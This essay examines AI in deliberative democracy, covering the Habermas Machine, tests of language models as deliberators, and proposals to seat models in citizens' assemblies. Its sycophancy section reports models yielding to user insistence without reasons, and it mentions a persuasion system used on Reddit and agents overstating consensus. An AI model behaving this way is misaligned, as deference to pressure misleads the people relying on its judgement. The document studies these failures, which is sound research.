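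Using a machine does not require keeping people apart. In the trial by Li and colleagues, a chatbot prepared people for a discussion that they then had with one another. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of Stanford's platform for online Deliberative Polls, in which people in video discussions with an automated moderator rated the discussions about as highly as people with human moderators did. A human mediator who carried messages between separate rooms would isolate participants as much as the Habermas Machine does, so the objection is to caucus mediation, whether a person or a machine conducts it.

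### Consensus or clarified conflict

The critics also object to the machine's goal of agreement. Sætra points out that deliberative theory has moved away from Habermas's early emphasis on rational consensus towards pluralism and conflict. He thinks the friction that the machine removes is the most valuable part of the democratic process, because disagreement and emotion show people what others value. Alessandro Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the nature of an agreement that an AI generates.

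According to Palomo Hernández, the designers also misunderstood Habermas. They attribute to him the view that rational people will agree when they deliberate under ideal conditions. But in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". His theory requires people to be open to agreement when they argue, but they can be open to it and still disagree at the end.

The defenders reply that "common ground" means something weaker than consensus. In linguistics, it refers to what people accept for the sake of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that a statement could report that a group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which would give a later vote or negotiation a clearer agenda. The winning statement in the example, Statement C, does this. Palomo Hernández therefore goes too far in claiming that the design rules out ending with irreconcilable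 positions.

His criticism of what the designers rewarded is stronger. They trained the system to maximise endorsement and treated convergence as a success. Suppose a group of five is split three to two both before and after deliberating, but each side now understands why the other disagrees. Group agreement would be 20 points both times, so the measure would show no progress. The defenders' reply shows that the system could clarify conflict, but the experiments did not measure how well it does so.

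He complains that the system is utilitarian because it adds up everyone's satisfaction. This applies better to the researchers' 2022 prototype, which added up predicted levels of agreement, than to the 2024 system, which counts rankings.

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between AI that discovers consensus and AI that generates it. The online platform Pol.is is closer to the first kind. People post short statements and vote on one another's, and software groups participants with similar opinions and shows where the groups agree. Each statement has a human author who could explain it. The Habermas Machine writes new text, which Enríquez and colleagues think risks replacing human deliberation. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because participants can criticise the text and vote on it, as they might with a committee's draft.

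Choosing statements by their predicted popularity is riskier, because a vague statement can be popular when people read it differently. "The street should close at suitable times" might please the shopkeeper, the neighbour and the courier, who would then discover that they disagreed about which times were suitable. The system that the Zurich team used on Reddit also wrote sixteen candidates and had a model choose among them, but its purpose was to persuade people. This resemblance does not make the Habermas Machine manipulative, since people know they are using a machine and can reject its drafts.

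### Agreement and reflection

The experiments provide much better evidence of agreement than of reflection. People endorsed the statements and moved closer together, but they could have done both without examining their reasons. When the researchers asked about the effect of each discussion, people said in 30 percent of cases that their view had moved closer to the group's and in 60 percent that it had not changed, but these figures don't measure reflection either.

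In two-thirds of cases, people said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They may have learned something, or the machine may have written better than they did, especially as their opinions averaged only 65 words.

The most direct evidence comes from other questions in the same surveys. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about the issue and other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. The critiques are also some evidence of reflection, because it is hard to explain what is wrong with a statement without thinking about it. Many participants therefore probably reflected, but the researchers did not test whether participants' reasons had changed or whether they could explain the other side's reasons. Sætra notes that the researchers also did not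 measure respect, trust or empathy between participants.

*Agora* (2026) describes a tool that lets people practise finding consensus with AI personas based on real people's voices. The treatment group reported understanding others better than the control group did, by 0.82 standard deviations, and seemed to write better policy proposals. But both groups' proposals ended up with about the same predicted support, roughly 70 to 75 percent. The study was small, but its result suggests that a group can produce a popular statement without its members understanding one another any better.

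A fairer test of the Habermas Machine would have some groups talk among themselves for 15 minutes, others use the machine for 15 minutes, and others do both for a shorter time each. Afterwards, each person would write the best case for the opposing view, and people who hold that view would judge whether it fairly represented their reasons.

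## Language models tested as deliberators

A mediator such as the Habermas Machine can leave reflection to its users, but a language model that joins a discussion as a participant has to do some of the reflecting itself. To test whether models can do this, researchers have used surveys and scoring schemes that political scientists developed for people.

### 54 models and 526 people

Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) gave 54 language models the surveys used to calculate the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures how well people's agreement on considerations matches their agreement on options. The surveys came from 24 real cases of deliberation, and 526 people had answered them after deliberating. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of the people in the same case.

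In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reports that people averaged 0.34 and models 0.18, and that people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. But 23 of the models did consistently worse than people, while the other 31 were about level with people on average and were not systematically larger or newer than those 23. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the rest. Kreia Umbelino and Veri conclude that models are not ready to replicate human reasoning in deliberation, but that their use as assistants or representatives deserves more study.

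The comparison favoured the people, who had just deliberated, while the models had seen no transcript. Before deliberating, the Bloomfield jurors scored −0.07, which is below the models' average. The score also measures how well a model fits one group, so a model that connects considerations to options sensibly, but differently from twelve people in Queensland, could get a low score.

High scores are also hard to interpret. Suppose a spreadsheet copies the shopkeeper's final answers about the street closure. Its answers match hers perfectly, and they match the neighbour's and the courier's exactly as well as hers do. The average gap between *r* and *q* across its pairings with the three people is 0.1, so the spreadsheet scores 0.80. When each person is scored the same way against the other two, the shopkeeper gets 0.70, the neighbour 0.60 and the courier 0.50. The spreadsheet scores higher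 than all three people, although it has no preference to reconsider. A language model does much more than copy, but its score alone cannot show whether it reconsidered anything.

Veri is also involved in *Triage against the Machine*, a wider project at the Centre for Democracy Studies in Aarau, Switzerland, to test models with the DRI. The models answer alone, play roles and reason through simulated dialogues. According to the project description, the models will struggle because human deliberative reasoning is social. People work out together which reasons are relevant and then build them into a decision.

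In a conference paper with the same title, Veri and Niemeyer report a test on the regulation of human genome editing. They found that AI did well on specific matters but "dramatically fails to match human deliberation" in bringing the considerations together. They contrast the group reasoning that Mercier and Sperber describe with the "classic (syllogistic) model" that they attribute to AI. This describes language models poorly, because they learn from enormous amounts of text, including many arguments between people. The best way to test whether such training prepares a model to reason in a group is to put it in a group.

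### DelibSim

In an early test, *Towards Deliberating Agents* (2024), Karanam, Jahanbakhsh and Koyejo scored models' simulated policy discussions on an "LLM-Deliberation Quality Index". *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a much larger test presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces DelibSim, a program that simulates citizens' assemblies made up entirely of language models.

In each simulation, five agents, each a separate copy of a model, discuss a topic from a real assembly for two rounds, speaking in random order and reading everything said so far. Every agent completes the DRI survey before and after. Some groups receive only a basic instruction to deliberate, while others are also told to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. A third set takes the survey twice with no discussion in between. Eleven model configurations, twelve topics,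 three conditions and five repetitions make 1,980 runs. The models include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and two configurations mix models from different companies.

DelibSim's two main measures are the DRI and AQuA, an automated relative of the Discourse Quality Index that scores how people talk. Flechtner adds a measure of diversity, the average distance between the members' survey answers.

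| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (AQuA, from 0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The models' figures come from tests with the fuller instructions, except for discourse quality, which combines both kinds. The DRI rose most, by about 0.24, on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, topics where the dispute is more about values. Flechtner calls the discussions "procedurally excellent, epistemically shallow". In the transcripts, agents acknowledged one another and developed a shared position, but they rarely defended incompatible positions.

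The discourse scores support the first half of that verdict, but the second half is less certain. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the rise in DRI overlap, at −0.004 to 0.076 for models and 0.026 to 0.196 for people. Most model groups also consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions, which gave them little to disagree about. But mixing models from different companies raised the starting diversity only to about 9.5, so identical copies do not fully explain the low diversity.

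Flechtner treats good discourse, a rise in the DRI and diversity as necessary conditions for deliberation. This is too strict, because the DRI did not rise in three of the nineteen human forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, and it would be strange to conclude that nobody in them deliberated.

### Whether the agents respond to one another

Under the mutual definition, a change in an agent's answers matters only if another participant's words caused it. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this directly with six models, including the recent GPT-6-sol. They gave each agent the profile of a Korean citizen and put three supporters and three opponents of a policy in each group. In one condition, the agents read the whole discussion and took turns speaking for three rounds. In the other, a "sealed monologue", each agent saw only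 its own earlier turns.

Between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides during the discussions, but in five of the six models, the sealed groups ended with nearly the same split. The other participants had some influence, mostly on the one question that divided the agents at the start. On six of seven questions, groups ended in about the same place whether they had started all on one side, all on the other or evenly divided. This suggests the agents were drifting towards a position the model already tended to take.

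A mutual discussion should go differently depending on what the others say, and these discussions mostly did not. The monologues might still count as a form of "deliberation within", since each agent could have been imagining the other side, and some agents probably did produce good objections to their own positions.

Jang and colleagues also found that agents changed sides much less often when given a one-line reminder of their starting position. DelibSim's second survey shows each agent its own earlier answers, which may be part of why the changes it measured were small. Rerunning DelibSim without showing those answers would be a simple way to check.

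Agents can also converge too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed the four-card logic puzzle and gave each person's initial answer to an agent. In the two most careful comparisons, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their consensus did not indicate whether they were right.

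The evidence for machine deliberation is better on questions with checkable answers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussion among small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved their judgement more than combining their separate answers did. This held for estimating quantities, forecasting events and detecting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger AI agent. The individual models' answers improved too, so language models can apparently use what another model writes, despite the trouble with Jang and colleagues' agents. A policy question has no correct answer to pull the discussion in the right direction, so a model's existing leaning may steer it instead.

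### Models as spokesmen for viewpoints

A language model that does not reflect might still speak usefully for a viewpoint that nobody in the room holds. This hope comes from discursive representation, the idea that a forum should include the relevant ways of thinking about an issue, whoever voices them. In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri bases LLM speakers on the reasoning patterns of members of real citizens' assemblies and asks whether they reproduce those members' arguments.

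Giving an agent a viewpoint is more promising than expecting it to infer one from a demographic profile. Before any discussion, Jang and colleagues compared their simulated citizens with national surveys. For a given demographic group, the two differed by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the agents matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51.

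Even basing agents on records of real people did not help much. Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two South Korean nuclear reactors. Among the real participants, support for finishing them stayed at about 59 percent during the final three-day session. In the simulations, all six models ended with a majority for stopping construction. The agents had a much more limited discussion than the people, with no experts to question, but five of the six models were also wrong about opinion before the discussion began.

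In a small pilot closer to Veri's idea, Flechtner sorted the members of three assemblies into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations. A model wrote a profile of each cluster's opinions without mentioning age, sex or occupation, and five agents, each given one profile, then deliberated. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the DRI did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the options, whereas people in the same assemblies had come to agree more about both, and more so about the options.

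Flechtner infers that models adjust their values to fit their policy preferences. The pilot does not establish this, because each agent was instructed to adopt its viewpoint "consistently". An agent that kept to its position was following instructions, as a good spokesman perhaps should. The clusters also varied greatly in size. On energy policy, one profile represented a single participant and another fourteen, yet each got one seat. Equal seating may be a sensible way to make sure a rare argument is heard, but it gives a poor estimate of what the assembly would have decided.

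If deliberation requires each side to be open to persuasion, an agent that speaks for other people has a further problem. Suppose it represents the couriers, and the shopkeeper offers a compromise. If the agent never changes its position, she can ask it questions but can't persuade it. If it accepts, no courier has been persuaded, and somebody still has to ask the couriers whether they would have accepted too.

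### Sycophancy

Language models are known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users because they press a view rather than because they give good reasons for it. This agreement can be mistaken for reflection. Researchers trace sycophancy partly to training on people's ratings of replies, since people tend to rate replies that agree with them higher.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models with extended reasoning switched off. A simulated user asked a question, then insisted on a particular answer for three more turns. The table shows how often models that did not agree at first agreed at the end.

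| Kind of question | Ended by agreeing |
|---|---|
| Facts that are easy to look up | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where it takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Exact values for things nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

How the user insisted made little difference. Repeating the claim worked in 15.0 percent of conversations, and adding a fallacy or an emotional appeal worked slightly less often. Whether the model could check the claim mattered more. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5 percent of the time when they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5 percent when they could. Yang and colleagues call it "deference" when a model gives in on a puzzle it cannot solve, and a "flip" when it gives in on one it can. Deference can be reasonable. When the researchers gave two of the models as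 much reasoning as possible, neither gave in on any of the logic or algebra problems.

The low rate for contested policies doesn't show that the models were weighing reasons. Yang and colleagues attribute it to training that discourages models from taking sides, and it is hard to change a model's position if it never takes one. Models have no such training for personal choices, where they usually ended up agreeing with the user. She may well know best about her own life, but she had only insisted, without giving reasons. A chatbot that agrees so easily is unlikely to prompt her to reconsider what she wants.

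Pressure can also come from other agents. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that when the other three agents in a group all disagreed with a model on a moral question, more capable models gave way 41.5 percent of the time and less capable ones 91.5 percent. More capable models may therefore be more independent, but reflection requires more than independence, since a model could avoid sycophancy entirely by never changing its answer.

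### Telling a reason from insistence

Mohsin (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, distinguishes giving in to pressure from ignoring evidence, and argues that ordinary training does not separate the two. Fixing one can make the other worse. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep correct answers when users objected without giving a reason. On one set of fact-checking questions, this training made one of the models 32.9 percentage points less likely to give in, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it received real evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence helped but did not remove the conflict.

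A test of reflection therefore has to vary reasons and pressure separately. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, do this with four versions of the same situation. Suppose a model advises the council on closing the shopping street and rates its support from 0 to 100. The new evidence is a count showing that most customers come on foot. The pressure is a message that the mayor wants the street closed and expects the model to agree. The model's ratings might look like this:

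| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 40 | 55 |
| New evidence | 60 | 70 |

The count raises the rating by 20 points without pressure from the mayor and by 15 with it, an average of 17.5. The mayor's wishes raise it by 15 points without the count and by 10 with it, an average of 12.5. This model responds to reasons, but it responds nearly as much to the mayor's wishes.

The comparison needs controls. In the versions without pressure, the mayor should still appear but express no wish, in case mentioning a mayor is enough to affect the answer. In the versions without new evidence, the model should get a remark that sounds favourable to the closure but contains no relevant information. Guo and Cui found that small models' results depended heavily on such choices and on the answer format. Telling a model to resist pressure sometimes moved it in the opposite direction,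 which isn't independence either, since the pressure still determines the answer.

This test works best when people agree on what counts as evidence. They often don't on questions of values, but a researcher could still give the model a sound argument and a flawed one of the same length and tone, for each side in turn. A model that changes its position equally in response to the sound and flawed arguments is not weighing them. The researcher could also ask later about a different street, to see whether the model applies the reason it accepted or has only changed one answer.

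Another approach is to keep the argument the same and change who is supposed to have made it. In every model Jang and colleagues tested, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source. When the researchers labelled it as the agent's own previous turn, between 81 and 93 percent changed sides. A speaker's identity can be relevant, as it was for the supposed shelter worker on Reddit. But a general argument about nuclear power is no better for having come from oneself, so these agents were responding to something other than the reasons.

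Researchers should also give such tests to people, who would not get perfect marks. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares eight models with people who had seen the same arguments, and finds that the models and the people agreed only slightly about which arguments should change someone's mind. This result doesn't show whether the models or the people judged the arguments better.

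### Does reflection need something at stake?

On a functional view, a future model that passed all these tests would be reflecting, because reflecting consists in responding to reasons in the right way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view of belief. He argued that a system has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. An advantage of the functional view is that it holds machines and people to the same standard. The researchers couldn't look inside the Bloomfield jurors' minds either, so they judged whether the jurors had reflected by what they said and how they filled in a survey.

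The opposing view is that reflection requires having something at stake. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. When the shopkeeper reconsiders the closure, she is deciding what to risk and what kind of neighbour to be. A model that ranks the closure first and then last has lost nothing and has nothing to regret. On this view, its answers discuss preferences and interests without expressing any.

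A model's lack of a stake in the particular decision does not rule it out as a deliberator, since courts exclude jurors who have one, and Keith and Koda did not need to live on the Bloomfield Track to think seriously about it. A more careful objection is that jurors, unlike a model, have lives that can go well or badly, so they know what it would mean to be cut off from a town, and they can be ashamed of having decided carelessly. The question is then whether this experience is part of reflecting or only a source of things to reflect on. If it is only a source, a model may be able to learn enough from what people have written, but if it is part of reflecting, no survey score could show that a machine reflects.

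The three objects of reflection in the definition are also progressively harder to attribute to a language model. A preference can be just a stable tendency to choose one option, and a functionalist can reasonably say that some models have those. Values are harder to attribute, though a model could in principle hold consistently to a standard and revise it for good reasons. Interests are harder still, because there is little reason to think that a street closure would be good or bad for a model. It could reason about the shopkeeper's interests but would have none of its own to reconsider.

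The functional view is more useful for research because it provides tests that a model can fail. Current models mostly fail these tests on contested questions, so even someone who accepts the view has no good reason yet to call the models reflective participants. Flechtner distinguishes between using a model as a tool, whose output people assess for themselves, and treating it as an "epistemic agent", whose contributions carry weight as its own reasoning. Flechtner thinks that people who argue with a model are already treating it as an epistemic agent. That does not follow, because the shopkeeper can argue with a chatbot to find the weak points in her own case, as a chess player practises against a computer, without caring whether she convinces it.

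## Proposals to seat a machine in a citizens' assembly

A language model that does not reflect could still help people who do. Several writers have suggested bringing one into an elected assembly or a citizens' assembly (a large minipublic that usually meets over several weekends). The model might advise members, represent absent people, or simulate the whole discussion. The proposals differ most in how much authority they would give the model.

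### Advisers

Špecián (2024) proposes in *Machine Advisors* that language models replace the human experts who brief an assembly. His assembly consists of several hundred elected representatives, not citizens chosen by lot, and it works in three stages: expert consultation, deliberation and a majority vote. The models take part only in the consultation. They have no vote, and the representatives may ignore their advice.

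He wants to solve the problem that experts are scarce, expensive and hard for laypeople to use. Most countries lack leading specialists in many fields, and those they do have mostly advise an assembly through written reports and hearings. Each specialist also knows only part of a question such as how to regulate AI, which involves computer science, economics and law. A representative could question a language model for as long as she liked, ask for a plainer explanation, and ask how the findings of one field bear on another.

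Špecián doesn't think a model's advice is neutral just because the model has no career to protect. Any briefing puts some points first and leaves others out, so the company that trained the model could impose its values on the assembly. He relies on the later stages to correct such faults. Representatives have to justify their claims in debate, and he expects most of the remaining errors to be random and to cancel out in the vote.

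That depends on the representatives making different mistakes. Suppose that 301 of them each have a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question of fact. The majority will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60 percent of the time if they all follow one model with the same accuracy. The model's answers may all lean the same way, even though private consultations feel independent because everyone asks her own questions. Špecián suggests consulting several models with different training and having them write dissenting opinions, as the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposed for human expert bodies. This would help if the models really differ.

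A citizens' assembly would need more protection than Špecián's parliament. He cites suggestive evidence that politicians deliberate better than ordinary citizens, and he expects them to be harder to manipulate. Human witnesses also provide a kind of evidence that a model cannot, because they can concede a point against their own side and a model has no side. The Queensland jurors took notice when a mayor did this.

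### Representatives

*Chatbot Democracy* (Croce, 2025) reviews possible jobs for chatbots in government and raises the possibility that they could act as "posthuman representatives" in a deliberative process. Such a chatbot might speak for people who cannot attend or are not yet born. It could also fill gaps left by random selection, since a group that makes up 1 percent of the population has about a 60 percent chance of having no member in an assembly of fifty.

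A chatbot may be worst at representing the people who most need representation. Nardine Alnemr, who studies deliberative democracy, argues in *Democracy and Artificial Intelligence* that such models make statistical inferences, so they capture typical views but miss the outliers, which a good forum seeks out. The simulated Korean citizens described earlier, who matched the real groups poorly, support her concern.

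A 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability tried a less ambitious version, a tool that followed the conversation and generated remarks that absent stakeholders might make. The students said it raised perspectives they had not considered, but they doubted its accuracy. The trial better supports using such a tool to prompt discussion than to represent absent people, because a remark can prompt useful discussion even if no absent person would have made it.

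*Habermolt* describes a public platform that goes further by having agents represent particular living people. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It checks the open deliberations at intervals she has chosen and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It then writes an opinion in her name and ranks the proposed group statements. The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. The user can edit or withdraw anything, and a weekly email shows her an action that may have misrepresented her.

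These agents have much more authority than Špecián's advisers, since their rankings decide the result. Users may not know about most of the deliberations their agents have joined. When someone adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next check in. Until then, the result depends partly on placements that neither the users nor their agents have made.

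The agents' opinions were also suspiciously similar. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who agree to one may have more definite views, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the models' own leanings seem to have replaced some of the users' views. Opinions from agents hosted outside the platform were just as similar, even though those agents probably ran on a wider range of models. This counts against Špecián's plan to use different models as checks on one another.

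### Simulated deliberations

In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) have GPT-4o play every part in a simulated deliberation. They instruct it to invent ten participants, look for missing perspectives and divide the participants into groups. The groups name the values at stake, propose policies and list the advantages and drawbacks of each. The participants then rank the policies.

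Rountree and Gastil suggest several uses for the simulation. A trainee facilitator could interrupt it, see how the participants react, and try again from the same point. A health official facing a new virus could have a transcript within minutes and use a short summary of it to get reactions from affected communities within 72 hours. Neither use relies on the simulation to make a decision. Rountree and Gastil reject using AI as a full substitute for human deliberation, calling this an "anti-democratic shortcut", and would mix simulated participants with real ones only when the stakes are low.

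However, they suggest that local governments short of money could use simulations in place of advisory minipublics, which comes close to the substitution they reject. This use requires much more accuracy than training does. A trainee can learn from handling an awkward speaker even if no one in town shares the speaker's views, but an official who wants to know what residents would conclude needs the simulation to be right. The simulated debates about South Korea's reactors produced the wrong majority.

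### The argument from standing

One argument against making a machine a member of an assembly concerns what the members are to one another. It draws on several theorists. In 1989, Joshua Cohen described ideal deliberation as taking place among equals who regard themselves as bound by its results. Gutmann and Thompson hold that citizens owe one another reasons. Aristotle thought that citizens rule and are ruled in turn, which is also part of the appeal of choosing people by lot. The argument runs:

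1. Partners in democratic deliberation have equal standing.
2. They are bound by the outcome.
3. They are answerable to one another for what they say.
4. They could change places.
5. A language model meets none of these conditions.
6. Therefore, it cannot be a partner in democratic deliberation.

Many people who already work in or around assemblies don't meet all four conditions either.

| | Equal standing | Bound by the outcome | Answerable | Could change places |
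|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member chosen by lot | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expert witness | no | sometimes | yes | usually |
| Facilitator | no | sometimes | yes | usually |
| Advocate for children | no | not as a child | yes | was once a child |
| Advocate for future people | no | no | only to the living | no |
| Language model | no | no | only its operator | no |

**Equality.** Witnesses and facilitators have no vote, and nobody thinks this wrongs them or makes them useless. But they help an assembly without being members of it, so they are not a counterexample to the premise. It is harder to explain why an assembly couldn't simply grant a model equal standing, as some have done for sixteen-year-olds and foreign residents. Those people already had lives that the decision would affect, and there is little reason to think a model does. It is also unclear what equality would mean for a program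 that its operator can copy. Five copies of a model could have one vote or five, and neither arrangement would clearly make them equal to a person. If a future system had interests of its own, only the problem of copies would remain.

**Being bound.** This condition is too strong if it means that the decision must affect each member personally, since a verdict need not affect the jurors personally. A more defensible version requires members to belong to the public in whose name the assembly decides, and to live under that public's laws in general. A witness from abroad doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a model. The company behind the model sometimes has a stake in the decision, for instance when an assembly considers how to regulate AI, but that is a reason to be wary of the model even as an adviser.

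An assembly can call back a witness who has misled it, and she may lose her reputation. It can also question a model, and may get fuller answers, but the model has nothing to lose. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI can contribute anything to Gillian Stamp's idea of "felt accountability", the sense of depending on the people one works with.

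A person or company can still answer for a machine's statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statement about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. That sort of responsibility may be enough when a machine advises an assembly, but it is not enough when the machine is a member, because the operator hasn't heard the other members and may not know what they heard from the machine.

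Advocates for future people are the closest human comparison to a machine in a citizens' assembly, because the people they represent can never dismiss them. But other participants can ask an advocate whether she believes what she says, and she has to go on living among the people who heard her.

**Changing places.** Ireland's assembly on abortion included men, who would never need an abortion, so this condition can't require that people could literally swap positions. Habermas's weaker idea of ideal role-taking is that everyone affected considers a proposal from everyone else's point of view. A model can write persuasively from the courier's point of view, but the shopkeeper cannot usefully ask how the street closure would affect the model. Rountree and Gastil cite research suggesting that people are less considerate towards chatbots than towards other people, for example by making less effort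 to clear up misunderstandings. The studies date from 2017 or earlier, so people may treat today's more fluent models differently.

Some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't meet the last two conditions because they can't answer for a claim or imagine how a policy looks to someone else. Yet an assembly on social care that ignored them would wrong them. They are owed a hearing because the policy affects their lives, whether or not they can debate it. The argument therefore needs to separate being owed a hearing from being able to argue as a partner. A current language model has no good claim to either, so the duty to hear these people does not support giving it a seat.

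On the weaker readings of "being bound" and "changing places", the argument is a good reason not to make a model a member of an assembly, but it does not show that the assembly should refuse to consult one.

### Advising and taking part

An adviser gives an assembly material that it may use or ignore. A participant is owed a reply by the other members, and her agreement counts towards the group's. One way to tell the two roles apart is to ask what would happen if the assembly switched the machine off halfway through. Špecián's representatives would lose a source of information but would still make the decision. Switching off a Habermolt agent would remove a user's ranking from the result, so that user would lose a say.

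The agent itself would not be a partner in that case, but its user might be. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished two formal views of representation, one based on people authorising someone to act for them and the other on their being able to hold that person to account afterwards. Habermolt's users authorise their agents by signing up and can hold them to account by correcting them. The agents therefore have a stronger claim to represent someone than an invented resident, whom nobody authorised. But users can correct an agent only if they notice what it did, and the platform's main attraction is that they don't have to pay attention.

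Using a chatbot to speak for absent people is easier to defend if the assembly treats its output as a labelled exhibit, with no vote and no right to a reply. People can also take on this role themselves, as some residents of the Japanese town of Yahaba did when they deliberated as if they were living there in 2060. They could not know what people in 2060 will want any better than a chatbot could, but they could answer to their neighbours for what they had imagined.

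A machine without a vote can still influence an assembly. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved opinions largely by supplying a great deal of information quickly, and Špecián wants an adviser to supply information in this way. An assembly that consults a chatbot should therefore also hear from people who have reason to dispute its advice.

### Parts of democracy worth keeping by hand

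The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali base their case on what democratic procedures are for, rather than on who has the standing to be a partner. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), they argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, not only because they lead to good decisions, and that automating those parts destroys their value. They add that people who are unequal and deeply disagree need fair and transparent procedures to settle their differences, and that a language model could displace these procedures. They would keep models well away from formal decision-making, but see good uses for them in informal public life, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

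Suppose an agent could predict perfectly what the shopkeeper would conclude after a weekend of discussion, and the council counted its prediction as her vote. The result would be the same as if she had gone, but she would not have heard the courier's case or made up her own mind, and nobody would have had to answer her. Missing those things is a loss only if they matter in themselves, rather than just as ways of reaching the right result, and greater accuracy could not make up for that loss.

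Špecián explicitly judges democracy by how well it solves problems. Alnemr observes that the case for automation holds if democracy is only about the quality of decisions, but may not hold if it is also about morality and public reason. Experiments cannot settle that disagreement, but it matters less to Špecián's proposal than it might seem, because he leaves deliberating and voting to people.

Defenders of automation can reply that most people currently get none of these experiences. As Tessler and colleagues point out, assemblies take a lot of participants' time, do not scale to very large groups, and can over-represent people with more resources. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that AI can include tens of thousands of people by summarising what they write, translating between languages, and letting them contribute whenever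 they have time. In Fort Collins, Colorado, AI helped the city analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land use.

Weinberg acknowledges that if 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood, a summarising tool may fold them into a general category or drop them. Weinberg would therefore bar such tools from public deliberation unless independent tests show that they protect minority views about as well as human summarisers do.

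The reply is convincing for translation and flexible hours, which let more people deliberate. It is much weaker for agents and simulations, which can add opinions to a process without adding anyone who has listened or been heard. They might still be better than nothing where a council would otherwise consult nobody. The danger is that a council will cancel an assembly because a simulation is cheaper.

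### Does relying on AI weaken the skills of deliberation?

Chwalisz and colleagues give a different reason for keeping people involved, which is that assemblies train the citizens who attend them. They compare seven capacities to muscles, because people strengthen them with use and lose them without it. One of the seven, "vulnerability", means sharing feelings, tolerating conflict and feeling the weight of other people's experiences.

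| Capacity | AI use that replaces it | AI use that exercises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Inferring a member's view from her demographics | Asking her to state her values and examine tensions between them |
| Reasoning | Weighing the evidence for members | Turning a dense briefing into audio or video |
| Dialogue | Drafting a member's contribution | Translating speech as people talk |
| Vulnerability | Replacing personal testimony with a simulated persona | Pointing out an objection the group has passed over |
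| Collaboration | Telling the group what it concluded | Drafting a summary for the group to revise |
| Imagination | Describing the future for members | Finding earlier attempts at similar problems |
| Facilitation | Deciding who speaks and for how long | Reminding a novice facilitator who has not spoken |

The distinction between tools that complement an ability and tools that compete with it comes from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, who asks what happens when the tool is gone. People who train on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus complements their ability. A tool competes with an ability if people get worse at the task once they lose the tool.

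The same software can help or hinder deliberation. At a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, where members spoke seven languages, an AI tool gave each member a summary in their own language after a facilitator had checked it. Without it, some members could hardly have followed the others. But facilitators told Chwalisz and colleagues that a group loses energy when a model sorts its ideas into themes, and one called this sorting "the heart of the process". Facilitators have a professional interest in this view, but they have also watched many more groups sort their ideas than most researchers have.

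The evidence that AI weakens reasoning comes from studies conducted outside citizens' assemblies. According to Chwalisz and colleagues, a 2026 study by Liu and co-authors found that people who had used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they no longer had it. They also cite research on "cognitive debt" among people who write essays with an AI assistant, and a survey in which knowledge workers reported making less mental effort when they used AI.

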